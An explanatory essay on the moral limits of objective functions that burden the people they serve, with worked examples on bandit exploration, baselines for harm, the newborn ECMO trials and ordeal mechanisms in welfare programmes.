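# Moral limits on objective functions that impose hardship on the people they serve

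## How an objective function can impose hardship

An objective function is the quantity that a system's designers want it to maximise or minimise. It may be the average travel time of a navigation service's users, the number of a hospital's patients who survive, or the share of applications that a benefits office decides correctly. Optimisation is the search for the available option that gives this quantity its best value. The terms come from mathematics and engineering, but they apply to any organisation that ranks its choices by a number, whether clerks or software do the ranking.

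A constraint is a condition that an option must meet to be considered. A delivery firm may want to burn as little fuel as possible on condition that no driver works more than nine hours. It then rules out a ten-hour route, however much fuel that route would save. Gains elsewhere can make up for a loss within the objective function, but not for the breach of a constraint. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what the designer or the user cares about. Health is hard to measure and hospital discharges are easy to count, so a hospital may end up trying to increase discharges instead of improving health.

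Many systems that optimize an objective function exist to serve the people whose cases they handle, such as travellers, patients and applicants. These are the people served, as distinct from the system's owners and from bystanders. Even a system whose objective is their welfare can make some of their lives harder, because the objective function is usually a total or an average, which can improve while some people become worse off. Hardship means any loss of welfare, time, money, health or peace of mind that the system's operation causes a person. The moral question is when, if ever, a better total justifies imposing hardship.

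### A thousand commuters and an untested road

Suppose 1,000 commuters each make one trip, and the road they know takes 30 minutes. A second road has just opened. It takes 20 minutes with probability 0.2 and 45 minutes with probability 0.8, and the only way to find out which is for someone to drive it once. The time is the same for every driver, and extra traffic does not slow the road down. A navigation service assigns each commuter to a road, and its objective is to minimize the total driving time of all 1,000.

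The first driver on the new road can expect a trip of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 45 = 40 minutes, ten more than on the road she knows. The other 999 wait for the result and switch only if the new road is fast, so they risk nothing. If they switch, they save ten minutes each, or 9,990 minutes together. Since this happens with probability 0.2, their expected gain is 1,998 minutes, and sending her lowers the expected total from 30,000 minutes to 28,012. Each of the others expects to gain two minutes, so six of them would be enough to outweigh her expected loss of ten.

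Still, there is an 80% chance that she is worse off for driving 45 minutes and nothing changes for the 999.

Real services face a version of this choice. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) points out that a navigation application cannot be sure how congested a road is if no user has driven it recently. The application therefore offers the best known route most of the time and occasionally explores, which means choosing an option that looks worse now in order to learn whether it is better. The paper proposes to limit exploration by requiring that, given what the system knows, no recommendation leave a user with a worse expected result than she would have had by acting alone. This is an individual guarantee, which the system must keep for each person whatever the total effect. Applying it to the thousand commuters reverses the decision. Forty expected minutes is more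 than thirty, so the service cannot send anyone, and the group forgoes an expected net saving of 1,988 minutes.

### Four routes to hardship

The first driver loses ten minutes so that the system can learn. A system that learns only from the results of its own choices has to explore, which means making some choices that look second best. Mathematicians study this difficulty as the bandit problem. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, give lending as an example. A lender sees whether the people it lends to repay their loans, but never sees whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Refusing to explore therefore also harms people, in this case reliable borrowers whom the lender keeps rejecting because it never finds out that they would repay. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, is about systems that automatically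 run such experiments on users, in services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care.

Institutions can also use hardship to sort people. An ordeal is a burden with no value in itself, such as a queue, imposed so that only people who need a benefit enough will claim it. The philosophers Eyal and Herlitz list long waits, travel and form-filling as conditions for certain health services. They take their definition from *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, by the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), which refers to deadweight costs, meaning losses to the claimant that benefit nobody else.

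A third way an objective function can impose hardship is by rewarding accuracy that requires people to supply more proof. If a benefits office asks every claimant for a second medical certificate, it might catch a few false claims, but every honest claimant loses a day at the doctor's. Unlike an ordeal, which sorts people by what they will put up with, a demand for proof sorts them by what they can show, and the burden is only a side effect of getting the evidence. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the social burden as the least burden each qualified person must bear to get a favourable decision, averaged over all qualified people. This burden is zero if the institution already accepts every qualified person as she stands, as *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) explains. The 2018 paper finds a trade-off between the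 institution's accuracy and this burden when applicants can adjust what the institution sees.

Last, hardship can be a by-product of optimizing a proxy. A clinic that scores itself on patients seen per hour will shorten its consultations, and a patient with a complicated illness will have to come back three times, which improves the clinic's score.

These routes differ in what would happen if the hardship were removed and the rest of the arrangement stayed the same. If an empty test car had timed the new road, the navigation service would have all the data it needs and no commuter would have lost anything. If a database had confirmed the claimants' condition, the office could drop the second certificate without loss. A queue sorts people through the burden it imposes, so one that took no time or effort would deter nobody and sort nobody. Sparing patients the extra visits would bring the clinic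 closer to what its designers wanted, though it might lower the score.

### Who gets the return

Some hardship benefits the person who bears it. A runner trains through the winter because she wants to race in the spring, and a coach who makes her miserable in January may be serving her well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes a passage in which Nozick notes that each of us sometimes accepts pain for a greater benefit, and asks why some people should not likewise bear burdens that benefit others more. An objective function that adds up welfare treats both cases as a loss and a larger gain, and does not record whether the person who bears the loss also receives the gain.

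When each commuter makes only one trip, the later savings all go to other people. If all thousand instead drive the same way every morning, the first driver also benefits from whatever she discovers. From the second day on she expects to save two minutes a trip, so by the end of the sixth day she expects to have made up the ten minutes she lost. Her bad morning is then like the runner's January, because she gets the later benefit herself.

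A queue for a benefit is an awkward case, because a claimant who reaches the front may well be better off than if she had never joined. But the wait only delays a benefit she would rather have had without it, whereas training makes a runner faster. A claimant who gives up after an hour has waited and received nothing.

Another kind of hardship profits the owner. A subscription company that hides its cancellation form keeps collecting fees from customers who give up looking for it. The owner's interests can also affect the other cases. For example, a navigation company that sells its traffic data has a reason, not shared by its users, to send the first driver.

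### Harm compared with what?

A person can suffer hardship without being harmed. A patient who wakes in pain after successful surgery has suffered hardship, but she is better off than she would have been with the disease. Deciding whether she was harmed requires comparing her condition with another, called the baseline.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as harm. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) contrasts comparative accounts, on which being worse off constitutes harm, with non-comparative ones, on which being badly off is enough. Some comparative accounts compare a person with herself at an earlier time, and others with herself as she would otherwise have been. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace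 it. Anyone judging a public programme or a piece of software probably can't wait for those replacements, and has at least three baselines to choose from.

The most familiar baseline for harm is what would have happened otherwise. On this view, an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) takes this as its starting point. The view has trouble with cases where something else was about to cause the same loss. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp which rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so the view implies that the bombing did not harm them, though it seems plain that it did.

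A default is what the person would get without the system, and it is set in advance as the basis for comparison. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action or policy, such as a placebo to judge what a medicine did, or standard clinical practice to judge negligence. For the commuters, the default is 30 minutes.

The third candidate for the baseline is what the person is entitled to. Nozick used it in his work on coercion, which requires knowing whether a proposal would leave someone worse off. Kiener's *Coercion* retells his example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day offers to stop if the slave does a certain thing. The proposal is a gain for the slave compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody may beat him or own him at all. A system can lower people's expectations in a milder way. For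 example, an office that has always paid its claimants late does them no favour by paying one of them on time. The drawback of the entitlement baseline is that we must know what people are owed before we can say whether they were harmed, so we cannot use harm to help decide what they are owed.

A case from Beckers and colleagues, with one detail added, shows how the three standards can conflict. A hospital uses a program to read brain scans. The program is more accurate than human readers overall, but it misses some operable tumours, and a patient with one of these dies. The added detail is that the hospital would otherwise have bought a rival program, which would have missed the same tumour. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, she was no worse off. Compared with the default of having no such program, she was harmed, because a human reader would probably have found the tumour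 and she would probably be alive. Judged by entitlement, she was harmed if the hospital owed her a reading by a doctor, but not if it owed her only the most accurate method available. Beckers and colleagues regard the family's dispute with the hospital as a disagreement about the right default, and they consider it an advantage of their definition that it allows for such disagreement.

Suppose instead that the service never explores. If it had explored, each of the 999 commuters could have expected to save two minutes, so by the counterfactual test, not exploring harms them. Measured against the default of 30 minutes, not exploring harms no one; it only fails to make them better off. A critic of exploration will want to use the default, and a defender has some reason to resist it.

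Richens and colleagues show that, once the default is fixed, the expected change in welfare equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Expected harm counts only the cases in which the person ends up below the default, and expected benefit only those in which she ends up above it. For the first driver, the expected harm is 0.8 × 15 = 12 minutes and the expected benefit is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, a net loss of 10 minutes. A driver certain to lose 10 minutes would have the same net loss but no expected benefit.

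### A graver version, and three ways of judging it

In a medical version of the road example, a thousand patients have an illness that standard care relieves tolerably well. A new drug has a 0.2 probability of working better for all of them and a 0.8 probability of doing lasting injury to whoever takes it, and someone has to take it first to find out which. The arithmetic takes the same form as for the road, but the likely loss is much worse than a late arrival at work. Kannan and colleagues use drug trials to illustrate the objection that exploration may be repugnant when it means giving a patient a drug that one believes to be inferior, or even dangerous, in order to be surer of the statistics.

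How a loss comes about can also matter. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover unaided. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive, so an objective function that counts survivors scores them equally. But the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered without it, one in ten of all those treated, while the first kills nobody. The paper maintains that doctors systematically prefer the first.

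The counterfactual comparison behind this preference can give inconsistent rankings when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three treatments for tuberculosis in which B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They would define harm by expected utility instead, which always gives a consistent ranking. But if survival is all that counts, the two treatments in the earlier example then rank equally again. Holding a single default fixed also avoids the inconsistency, since each treatment then has one figure for harm, but the results depend heavily on which default one picks.

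The test that applies to the first driver's case and the first patient's depends on the moral theory. Classic utilitarians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines them, hold that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative, with a benefit to one person counting as much as a similar benefit to any other. They ask whether the others' expected gains exceed the first person's expected loss, once every effect is counted.

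Defenders of rights hold that nobody may do certain things to a person, even to produce a better overall outcome. Nozick called such limits side constraints. Defenders of rights ask whether sending the driver or dosing the patient violates one of these limits, and whether the driver or patient has waived the right not to be treated that way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* sets out the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if any principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Contractualists who hold this view compare the objection of the person who goes first with the objections the others would have to a rule that spared her, one at a time, without adding the others' objections together.

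## Hardship as the price of learning

Mathematicians named the multi-armed bandit problem after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and she learns about a machine only by playing it. When the problem concerns people, a system serves users one at a time. It gives each user one option, such as a road, a drug or a news story. It can record how that option turns out for her, but never how she would have fared with the others.

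At every step the system can exploit, which means choosing the option with the best record so far, or it can explore. The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward lost by not having chosen the best option from the start. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(t) is the average reward of the option that user t receives, then after T users

Regret(T) = [μ* − μ(1)] + [μ* − μ(2)] + … + [μ* − μ(T)].

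Suppose drug A cures 50 per cent of patients and drug B cures 60 per cent, but the system does not know this. Each patient who gets A adds 0.1 to the regret. A thousand such patients add 100, the number of extra cures expected if they had all received B. Because regret is a total, it does not record who bore the losses, so a small loss to each of a hundred people counts the same as a loss a hundred times as large to one person.

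### Why a system that never explores can stay wrong

A greedy algorithm always exploits. Suppose it tries each drug once and then always chooses whichever has the higher cure rate so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A cures its first patient and B fails. B's cure rate is then zero, and A's can never fall to zero because A has already cured someone, so the algorithm gives A to every later patient. After 10,000 patients, it has cured about 1,000 fewer than B would have, and it has no evidence that B is better.

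Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) state in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that, in many settings, a greedy algorithm has a fixed probability of losing a fixed amount on every round. Algorithms that explore can hold total loss, or regret, to roughly the square root of the number of users, even in the worst case. Ignoring constants, regret is 100 for 10,000 users and 1,000 for a million, so the average loss per user shrinks as the system serves more people.

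One common way to explore is optimism under uncertainty. The algorithm adds a bonus to each option's average, which is larger when fewer people have tried the option. Drug B failed for the one patient who took it, so its average is zero, but its bonus is large enough that the algorithm will eventually try it again.

Another way is to leave the choice partly to chance. *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (Thompson, 1933) introduced this approach. If the evidence gives a probability P that one treatment is better, the next individual should receive it with probability P. Thompson saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide action that could not wait for more. He worked in Yale's pathology department, and his language of rival "treatments" suggests patients, but *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) defined a treatment broadly enough to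 cover any way of dealing with a class of things.

The rule lets us calculate how much added risk the next patient bears so that the system can learn. Suppose P is 0.8. If a doctor simply gave her the more promising treatment, she would get the inferior one with probability 0.2. Under Thompson's rule, that probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the added risk is 0.12. In a conventional trial that tosses a coin for each patient, the probability would be 0.5 and the added risk 0.3.

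Thompson tested the rule with a cardboard box of ball bearings, some of which he had dulled in copper sulphate, and used their random order to assign treatments. In one set of runs, the worse treatment always failed and the better one failed half the time. The rule assigned the worse one between 5 and 9 times out of 40. When he gave the worse treatment a lucky start, the assignments soon shifted to favor the better one, which might never have happened with a greedy algorithm.

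### The complaint of the present user

The patient who faces a risk of 0.32 instead of 0.2 might object that she came to be treated and that the extra risk does not benefit her. Kannan and colleagues illustrate this objection with drug trials. The trade is worse than an ordinary one between two people, because the gain is uncertain and nobody yet knows which later patients will benefit.

In a talk, Bird and colleagues sorted the ethical demands under three headings: respect for persons, which requires protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, which requires keeping the risk to users low; and justice, which requires distributing that risk fairly. A system could do well on one and badly on another. For example, a music service that always tested new songs on the same few listeners would expose them to only a tiny risk but distribute it unfairly.

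The burden can fall on people other than the one whose case the system decides. Kannan and colleagues mention parole, where exploring would mean releasing a prisoner whom the system rates as likely to commit a violent crime. The release would benefit the prisoner but put the public at risk.

A defender of exploration can reply that today's user benefits from what earlier users went through. The drug that now looks best looks that way because somebody took it before there was evidence. This reply works for later patients but not for the first, who had no earlier patients to benefit from. The defender can also point to the harm that occurs without exploration. A predictive policing program records crime mainly in the places where it sends officers, so if it never sends them elsewhere, its data will keep directing them back to the same places. Kannan and colleagues cite research that traces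 such feedback loops to a lack of exploration. Residents of a neighbourhood that the police patrol too heavily could therefore complain that the system is unfair because it explores too little.

### A cost that other people's presence brings

In economics, an externality is a side effect that one party has on another. Raghavan and colleagues interpret exploration as an externality that future users impose on the current one, since the system passes over the best-looking option only to learn something that will help future users. If the current user were certain to be the last, the system would have no reason to give her anything but the best-looking option. The designer chooses exploration on future users' behalf, so the designer, rather than those users, owes her a justification.

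The paper then examines whether one group's presence can make another group worse off. In its example, two bridges with unknown travel times lead to the same destination. Of 10,000 drivers, about 9,500 belong to the majority and can reach only the top bridge. The other 500 or so are the minority, of whom about 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and about 25 can reach either. The system can choose a bridge only for those 25, so only they can lose if it chooses badly.

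Suppose the system runs an optimistic algorithm on the minority alone. It soon has data from hundreds of trips over the bottom bridge and hardly any over the top one, so it sends the 25 over the top bridge to learn more about it. When the majority is included, the system has the most data on the top bridge, so it sends the 25 over the bottom one instead. The majority's presence therefore makes the 25 worse off if the top bridge is faster, and better off if the bottom bridge is faster.

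Raghavan and colleagues prove this for LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm. When the top bridge is better, the minority's expected regret stays below a fixed limit if the algorithm serves the minority alone, but grows at least in proportion to the square root of T if it serves everyone. When the bottom bridge is better, the results are reversed. A single policy would be best for all the groups, so the loss comes entirely from how the system learns. More data can therefore lead to worse results for some of the people who supply it.

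But the loss in the example is small. In the proof, the bridges differ by 1 divided by the square root of the number of drivers, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. With a million drivers, the difference is 0.001. About 2,500 people have a choice, so together they can lose at most about 2.5, the value of two or three perfect trips. The result shows that such harm is possible and how it grows with the number of users, but it gives no reason to think that real minorities lose much this way.

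The paper proves that no algorithm can always give the minority the better of two results, the one with the majority and the one without. Suppose that each bridge is equally likely to be the faster one. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how well the data can tell the two cases apart. Each trip adds at most 7/(2T) to it, so T trips add at most 3.5, however large T is. The evidence therefore never becomes conclusive. Any algorithm has to send the 25 mostly one way or mostly the other, and it runs a substantial risk of choosing wrongly, with an expected regret that again grows with the square root of T. This holds even for an algorithm that ignores the majority's data. If the minority demanded to be kept separate, it would escape the harm in one case but lose the help in the other.

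### When varied users make exploration unnecessary

A greedy algorithm would resolve the present user's complaint because it always gives her what looks best, but it may never learn. Raghavan and colleagues, building on Kannan and colleagues, identify conditions under which it does learn.

A list of numbers describes each option for a given user, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are unknown but the same for every option and every user. The numbers also vary a little at random from one user to the next, independently of one another. Serving one user well therefore also gives the system information about options it has not tried. If an option's numbers are exactly halfway between those of two options that earlier users received, the average of those users' rewards is a fair estimate of its reward. The variation among users provides information that the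 system would otherwise need deliberate experiments to get.

Given such data, a greedy algorithm that updates in batches does as well as any algorithm could on the same problem, apart from factors that grow only as powers of the logarithm of T. Under some further assumptions, its regret is at most about the cube root of T, which is 100 for a million users, compared with 1,000 for the square root. The minority's regret is also close to the lowest any algorithm could achieve, with or without the majority. The impossibility result doesn't apply to such data, because in its two-bridge example the descriptions never vary and a trip over one bridge reveals nothing about the other. The guarantees weaken as the random variation gets smaller.

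This result depends heavily on the assumption that all options share the same weights. Kannan and colleagues also study the case where each option has its own weights. In that case, the greedy algorithm needs a "warm start", a small number of observations of every option before it begins, so some users must still try each option first. The number of observations does not grow with T, but without the warm start, regret can keep growing in direct proportion to the number of users, even when the data vary.

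A news site fits the favourable case fairly well, because the same few features may predict interest in every article. A new drug probably does not, because the records of a thousand patients on standard care contain a lot of information about that care but little about a compound none of them has taken.

### The newborn life-support trials

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, passes a baby's blood through an artificial lung outside the body while her own lungs recover. By the early 1980s it had shown encouraging results in newborns with severe respiratory failure, and doctors had to decide how to test it against conventional treatment when many of the babies given the less effective treatment would die.

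The University of Michigan's trial, published in 1985, used a randomised play-the-winner rule, a relative of Thompson's. The rule assigns treatments as if by drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Each survival adds a ball for the treatment the baby received, and each death adds a ball for the other. After one survival with ECMO and one death without it, the urn holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, so the next baby has a 75 per cent chance of ECMO. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a review of such methods, reports that of the 12 babies in the trial, the 11 who received ECMO all lived and the one who received conventional treatment died.

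The rule worked about as well as it could have for the babies in the trial, but it produced weak evidence. Only one of the twelve received conventional treatment, and that child might have been the sickest.

A team at Harvard tried again with a two-phase trial, described in Ware (1989), *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. The team first randomised babies between the treatments, then stopped randomising and assigned the next 20 to ECMO, of whom 19 survived. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that, over both phases, 28 of 29 babies survived with ECMO and 6 of 10 with conventional treatment. So in the first phase, all nine ECMO babies survived and four of the ten others died. If four of those 19 babies would have died under either treatment, chance would have put all four in the conventional group about 5 per cent of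 the time. Ware concluded that ECMO improves survival and estimated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the improvement was at least 13 percentage points.

The introduction to the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) still called the treatment's value controversial, because people interpreted the evidence differently. The trial randomised babies to conventional care or to referral to one of five ECMO centres, without shifting the odds towards the treatment that was doing better, and measured survival to the age of one without severe disability. Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* reports that among 185 infants from 55 hospitals, 68 per cent survived with ECMO and 41 per cent without it. In two groups of about 92 babies, that means roughly 30 deaths with ECMO and 54 with conventional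 care. Anthony (1996), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for term neonates with severe respiratory failure*, judged the UK trial the most reliable of the studies and recommended the treatment.

### Did sparing the early babies expose later ones?

The American designs weakened the evidence. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, Ware accepted that a trial with controls treated at the same time would have been more persuasive, but he was unwilling to go on randomising infants when the results already pointed strongly one way. Looking back on the British trial in *Our study 20 years on*, Macrae and Field (2016) say that ECMO spread quickly in the United States, but that the poor quality of the two American trials held it back elsewhere.

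If the Harvard team had kept randomising, about ten of its last 20 babies would have received conventional treatment. At the death rate of the first phase, four of those ten would have died, whereas ECMO would probably have lost one at most. The switch to ECMO therefore saved perhaps three or four lives. In the British trial, about 54 of the babies in conventional care died. At the ECMO group's death rate, about 29 would have died, 25 fewer. If three or four more deaths at Harvard would have persuaded British doctors to adopt ECMO without a trial of their own, then by this rough calculation the switch led to many more deaths than it prevented.

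That condition is doubtful. Macrae and Field mention particular concern about the lack of evidence on cost-effectiveness, and ten more control patients at Harvard would not have relieved that concern. *The Parachute Problem*, a philosophical study of the dispute, notes that both ECMO and conventional care kept changing during the trials, and that doctors disagreed about whether and when a baby needed ECMO at all. On its account, the randomised trials did not settle that question. The slow spread of ECMO, rather than the British trial, kept it from the 54. Only a few centres offered the treatment, so without the trial most of the babies would probably have had conventional care anyway. Compared with that, the trial gave half of them a better chance and left the rest no worse off. The weak American evidence was one of several causes of the slow spread.

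The 1985 trial was too small, and its adaptive rule made things worse by leaving it with a single control. Even with six babies in each group, a trial of 12 would have settled little. If three babies had died, chance alone would have put all three deaths in the conventional group about one time in eleven.

The trial did affect later patients in another way. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports that researchers made little use of adaptive allocation for the next 20 years, largely because of the controversy. One exception was a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which began with a period that kept the groups from becoming too unequal before the play-the-winner rule took over. This period resembles the warm start that a greedy algorithm needs. A limited number of early patients bear more risk so that the system has results to compare before it begins to favour the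 treatment that is doing better.

### Who goes first, and how often

If somebody has to go first, it matters whether it is always the same person. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies services that the same people use repeatedly, such as a navigation app. Conditions change from day to day but stay the same within a day, so late travelers benefit from what early travelers find out about the roads. The paper measures the resulting unfairness as envy, the largest gap between any two users' total rewards.

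Its simplest example has two users and two options. Each option's value for the day is a random number between 0 and 1. The first user gets option 1. If it turns out to be worth at least 0.5, the second user gets it too; otherwise she gets option 2. The first user can expect a value of 0.5. Half of the time, the second user gets an option already found to be good, worth 0.75 on average. The other half, she gets an untested one, worth 0.5 on average, so overall she can expect 0.625.

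If the same person goes first on 200 mornings, she can expect to end up 25 behind. If a coin flip decides the order each morning, the gap will typically be about 4, and either person may be ahead. The paper's general results follow the same pattern, with envy growing in proportion to the number of days in the worst order of arrival and roughly with the square root of that number in a random order. If the system can nudge people to come earlier or later, it can keep envy below a limit that does not depend on the number of days.

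Total reward in this model is the same whoever goes first, because all users have the same preferences. An objective function that maximises the total therefore gives the designer no reason for or against rotating the burden. The person who always goes first is no worse off than if she acted alone, since any untested option is worth 0.5 on average. She can complain about her share of the gains, but her complaint is weaker than that of the commuter whose untested road was expected to take ten minutes longer. Taking turns also requires that people come back, so it can't spread the burden among newborns with failing lungs, who each have only one turn.

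Users also differ in how much experimenting they can tolerate. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) examines the point at which showing people more varied and unfamiliar items stops helping them. The study ran four recommendation models on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people and about 19 million music-listening records from 1,000 people. Users with short histories tended to reach that point sooner, so a service that gives everyone the same amount of novelty may burden its newcomers most.

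The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers relied on differences between the models rather than varying the amount of exploration themselves. The variety they studied also serves mainly to give lesser-known items more exposure, not to help the system learn. They judged a list's usefulness partly by whether it contained the item the person later chose, although the people in the records had never seen the lists. A varied list can fail that test and still contain something the person would have enjoyed.

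## Hardship as a test of need or merit

A benefits office often cannot see how much a benefit would help each claimant, and claimants have a reason to exaggerate. With an ordeal, the office can judge need by what people will put up with. Eyal and Herlitz (2020), in *Symposium*, quote the case that Nichols and Zeckhauser used in 1982. A transfer is worth 100 units of welfare to one person and 10 to another, and the office imposes an ordeal that takes 11 units from anyone who claims. The needier person still claims and gains 89 overall. The other would lose 1 by claiming, so she does not claim.

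Suppose the office has one transfer to give. A lottery between the two people would produce 55 on average, so the ordeal does much better. Now suppose the transfer is worth 85 to the less needy person instead of 10. The ordeal must then impose a burden of about 86 to keep her away, which leaves the needier person with 14, whereas the lottery would produce 92.5 on average.

An ordeal must impose a burden slightly greater than the benefit's value to the people the office wants to deter. The people it wants to help bear the same burden, so they gain only the difference between the benefit's value to them and its value to those deterred. If those values are a and b, the ordeal produces about a − b and the lottery (a + b)/2, so the ordeal does better only when a is more than three times b. Ordeals suit cases where many people want a benefit a little and a few want it badly. Where needs are close,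 the ordeal destroys most of the benefit.

The arithmetic also assumes that a queue is equally burdensome for everyone. Zeckhauser (2020), in *Strategic sorting*, gives the example of a severely ill single parent with three young children, who needs care badly but would find it very hard to wait, and another patient who enjoys sitting with a magazine. If the burden of queueing is 120 for the parent and 5 for the magazine reader, the parent stays at home and the reader collects a transfer worth 10 to her. The total net benefit is then 5, far below that of the lottery.

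### Setting the size of an ordeal

More often an office provides a subsidised service and wants fewer people to use it for small benefits. Zeckhauser gives an example in which a treatment costs 10 to provide and the patient pays 1. The right ordeal depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, a thousand patients would come at a price of 1, but only a hundred would come at the full price of 10. The best ordeal then imposes a burden on each patient equivalent to paying another 8, which reduces the number who come to 111. By these figures, the provider saves about 8,000, and patients, including those who give up, lose the equivalent of about 2,200.

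The best ordeal falls to 3.5 with an elasticity of 0.5, and to zero at about 0.11. Nobody has a gall bladder removed because the operation is cheap, so a queue for it would burden patients and deter almost no one.

These results include the patients' losses. A provider that counted only its own spending would keep lengthening the queue, because every patient who gives up saves it another 9. Zeckhauser, who defends ordeals, complains that managers of hospitals and health plans may track staff costs and revenue to the dollar but never even roughly estimate the burden on patients.

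### When an ordeal beats equal payments

A government that cannot tell who is needy could also give everyone the same amount. In *Equity-efficiency trade-off in quasi-linear environments*, Dworczak (2023) asks when a government with a fixed budget should do this and when it should reserve some of the money for people who complete an ordeal. In his model, a dollar does more good for some people than for others, and the government cannot see for whom. He scales this good so that a dollar given to an average person counts as 1.

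Suppose the government offers an extra $10 to anyone who will queue. People who would pay more than $10 to avoid the queue ignore the offer. Those who accept would pay between nothing and $10 to avoid it, or $5 on average if these amounts are evenly spread. Each $10 payment therefore leaves the recipient only $5 better off on average. If a dollar does one unit of good for the average person, the same $10 shared equally among everyone would do 10 units. The queue is worthwhile only if each dollar of the $5 that queuers gain does more than 2 units. Dworczak shows more generally that some ordeal beats equal payments if the people who would pay least to avoid it value a dollar more than twice as much as the average person does.

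The result holds only if the ordeal is almost no burden for some people. If even the most willing person finds it an appreciable burden, a small ordeal for a small payment is never worthwhile, although a large one might be. The model also assumes that the payment is too small to change how much good a further dollar does.

An ordeal that is cheapest in money terms for poor people is not necessarily less unpleasant for them. Suppose an hour's wait is equally miserable for a rich person and a poor one, but a dollar does four times as much for the poor person. The poor person will then wait for a quarter of the money the rich person would require. The ordeal can select the right people even though they suffer as much as anyone else would, because they need the benefit too much to refuse it.

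Dworczak restates the condition for programmes in which a person is either eligible or not. The eligible share among those who find the ordeal least burdensome must be at least double the share in the whole group. If 30 per cent of the group are eligible, for example, at least 60 per cent of those people must be, so an ordeal cannot pass this test where more than half the group are eligible. Better records also weaken the case for ordeals, because an ordeal provides no further information once the office can observe everything that bears on need.

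His advice on design is slightly perverse, as he admits. Educated people, who are seldom the poorest, can complete a complicated form more easily, so the form may favor people with less need. Red tape that only wastes time, and that nobody can pay someone else to endure, may come closer to the best ordeal.

### Field evidence

In *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, Alatas and colleagues tested an ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages. The country's cash transfer programme usually enrolled candidates automatically if they passed a test of their assets. In some villages, the researchers instead required people to travel to a central site to apply and take the same test. Poor people were more likely to apply, even among those equally likely to pass, and the beneficiaries were much poorer than in the villages with automatic enrolment.

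When the researchers moved the application site further away, fewer people applied, but the extra distance deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. The paper estimates that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before they separated rich from poor detectably better.

Dworczak attributes the benefit of the trip mainly to the test that followed it. Ineligible people had some chance of passing by mistake, but too small to justify the journey. Combining a trip with a test can make the ordeal worthwhile even when the two people value the transfer at 100 and 85. If the needier person passes with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1, claiming is worth 80 to the first and 8.5 to the second before subtracting the burden of the trip. A burden of 9 is then enough to keep the less needy person away, whereas 86 would be necessary without the test.

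A small inconvenience had a similar effect in a trial in Kenya. According to Zeckhauser, the researchers delivered chlorine solution directly to some residents and gave others monthly vouchers to redeem for it at a local market centre. The vouchers greatly reduced the amount handed out, but hardly reduced the amount people used to treat their water. Much of the delivered solution had gone unused, so requiring the trip saved chlorine with little harm to anyone's health.

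Evidence from the United States is less favourable. Deshpande and Li (*Who Is Screened Out?*, 2019) studied the closure of Social Security field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. They compared areas around offices that closed with areas whose offices closed later, and found that applications fell by about 10 per cent while the number of people awarded benefits fell by about 16 per cent. Suppose 1,000 people had applied in one area and 400 had succeeded. A closure would then mean 100 fewer applications and 64 fewer awards. If all the lost awards came from people who stopped applying, 64 per cent of those people would have qualified, compared with 40 per cent of the original applicants.

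Some of the loss may instead have come from people applying badly without help. Either way, the closures made targeting worse by the programme's own standards. The losses were largest among people with little education and moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey.

Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, examined what happened when Massachusetts stopped automatically enrolling certain low-income people in subsidised health insurance and required them to take one extra step, choosing a plan. Enrolment fell by about a third, and those who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. Healthy people may value insurance less, as the theory of ordeals predicts, but they also cost little to insure, so keeping them out saves little.

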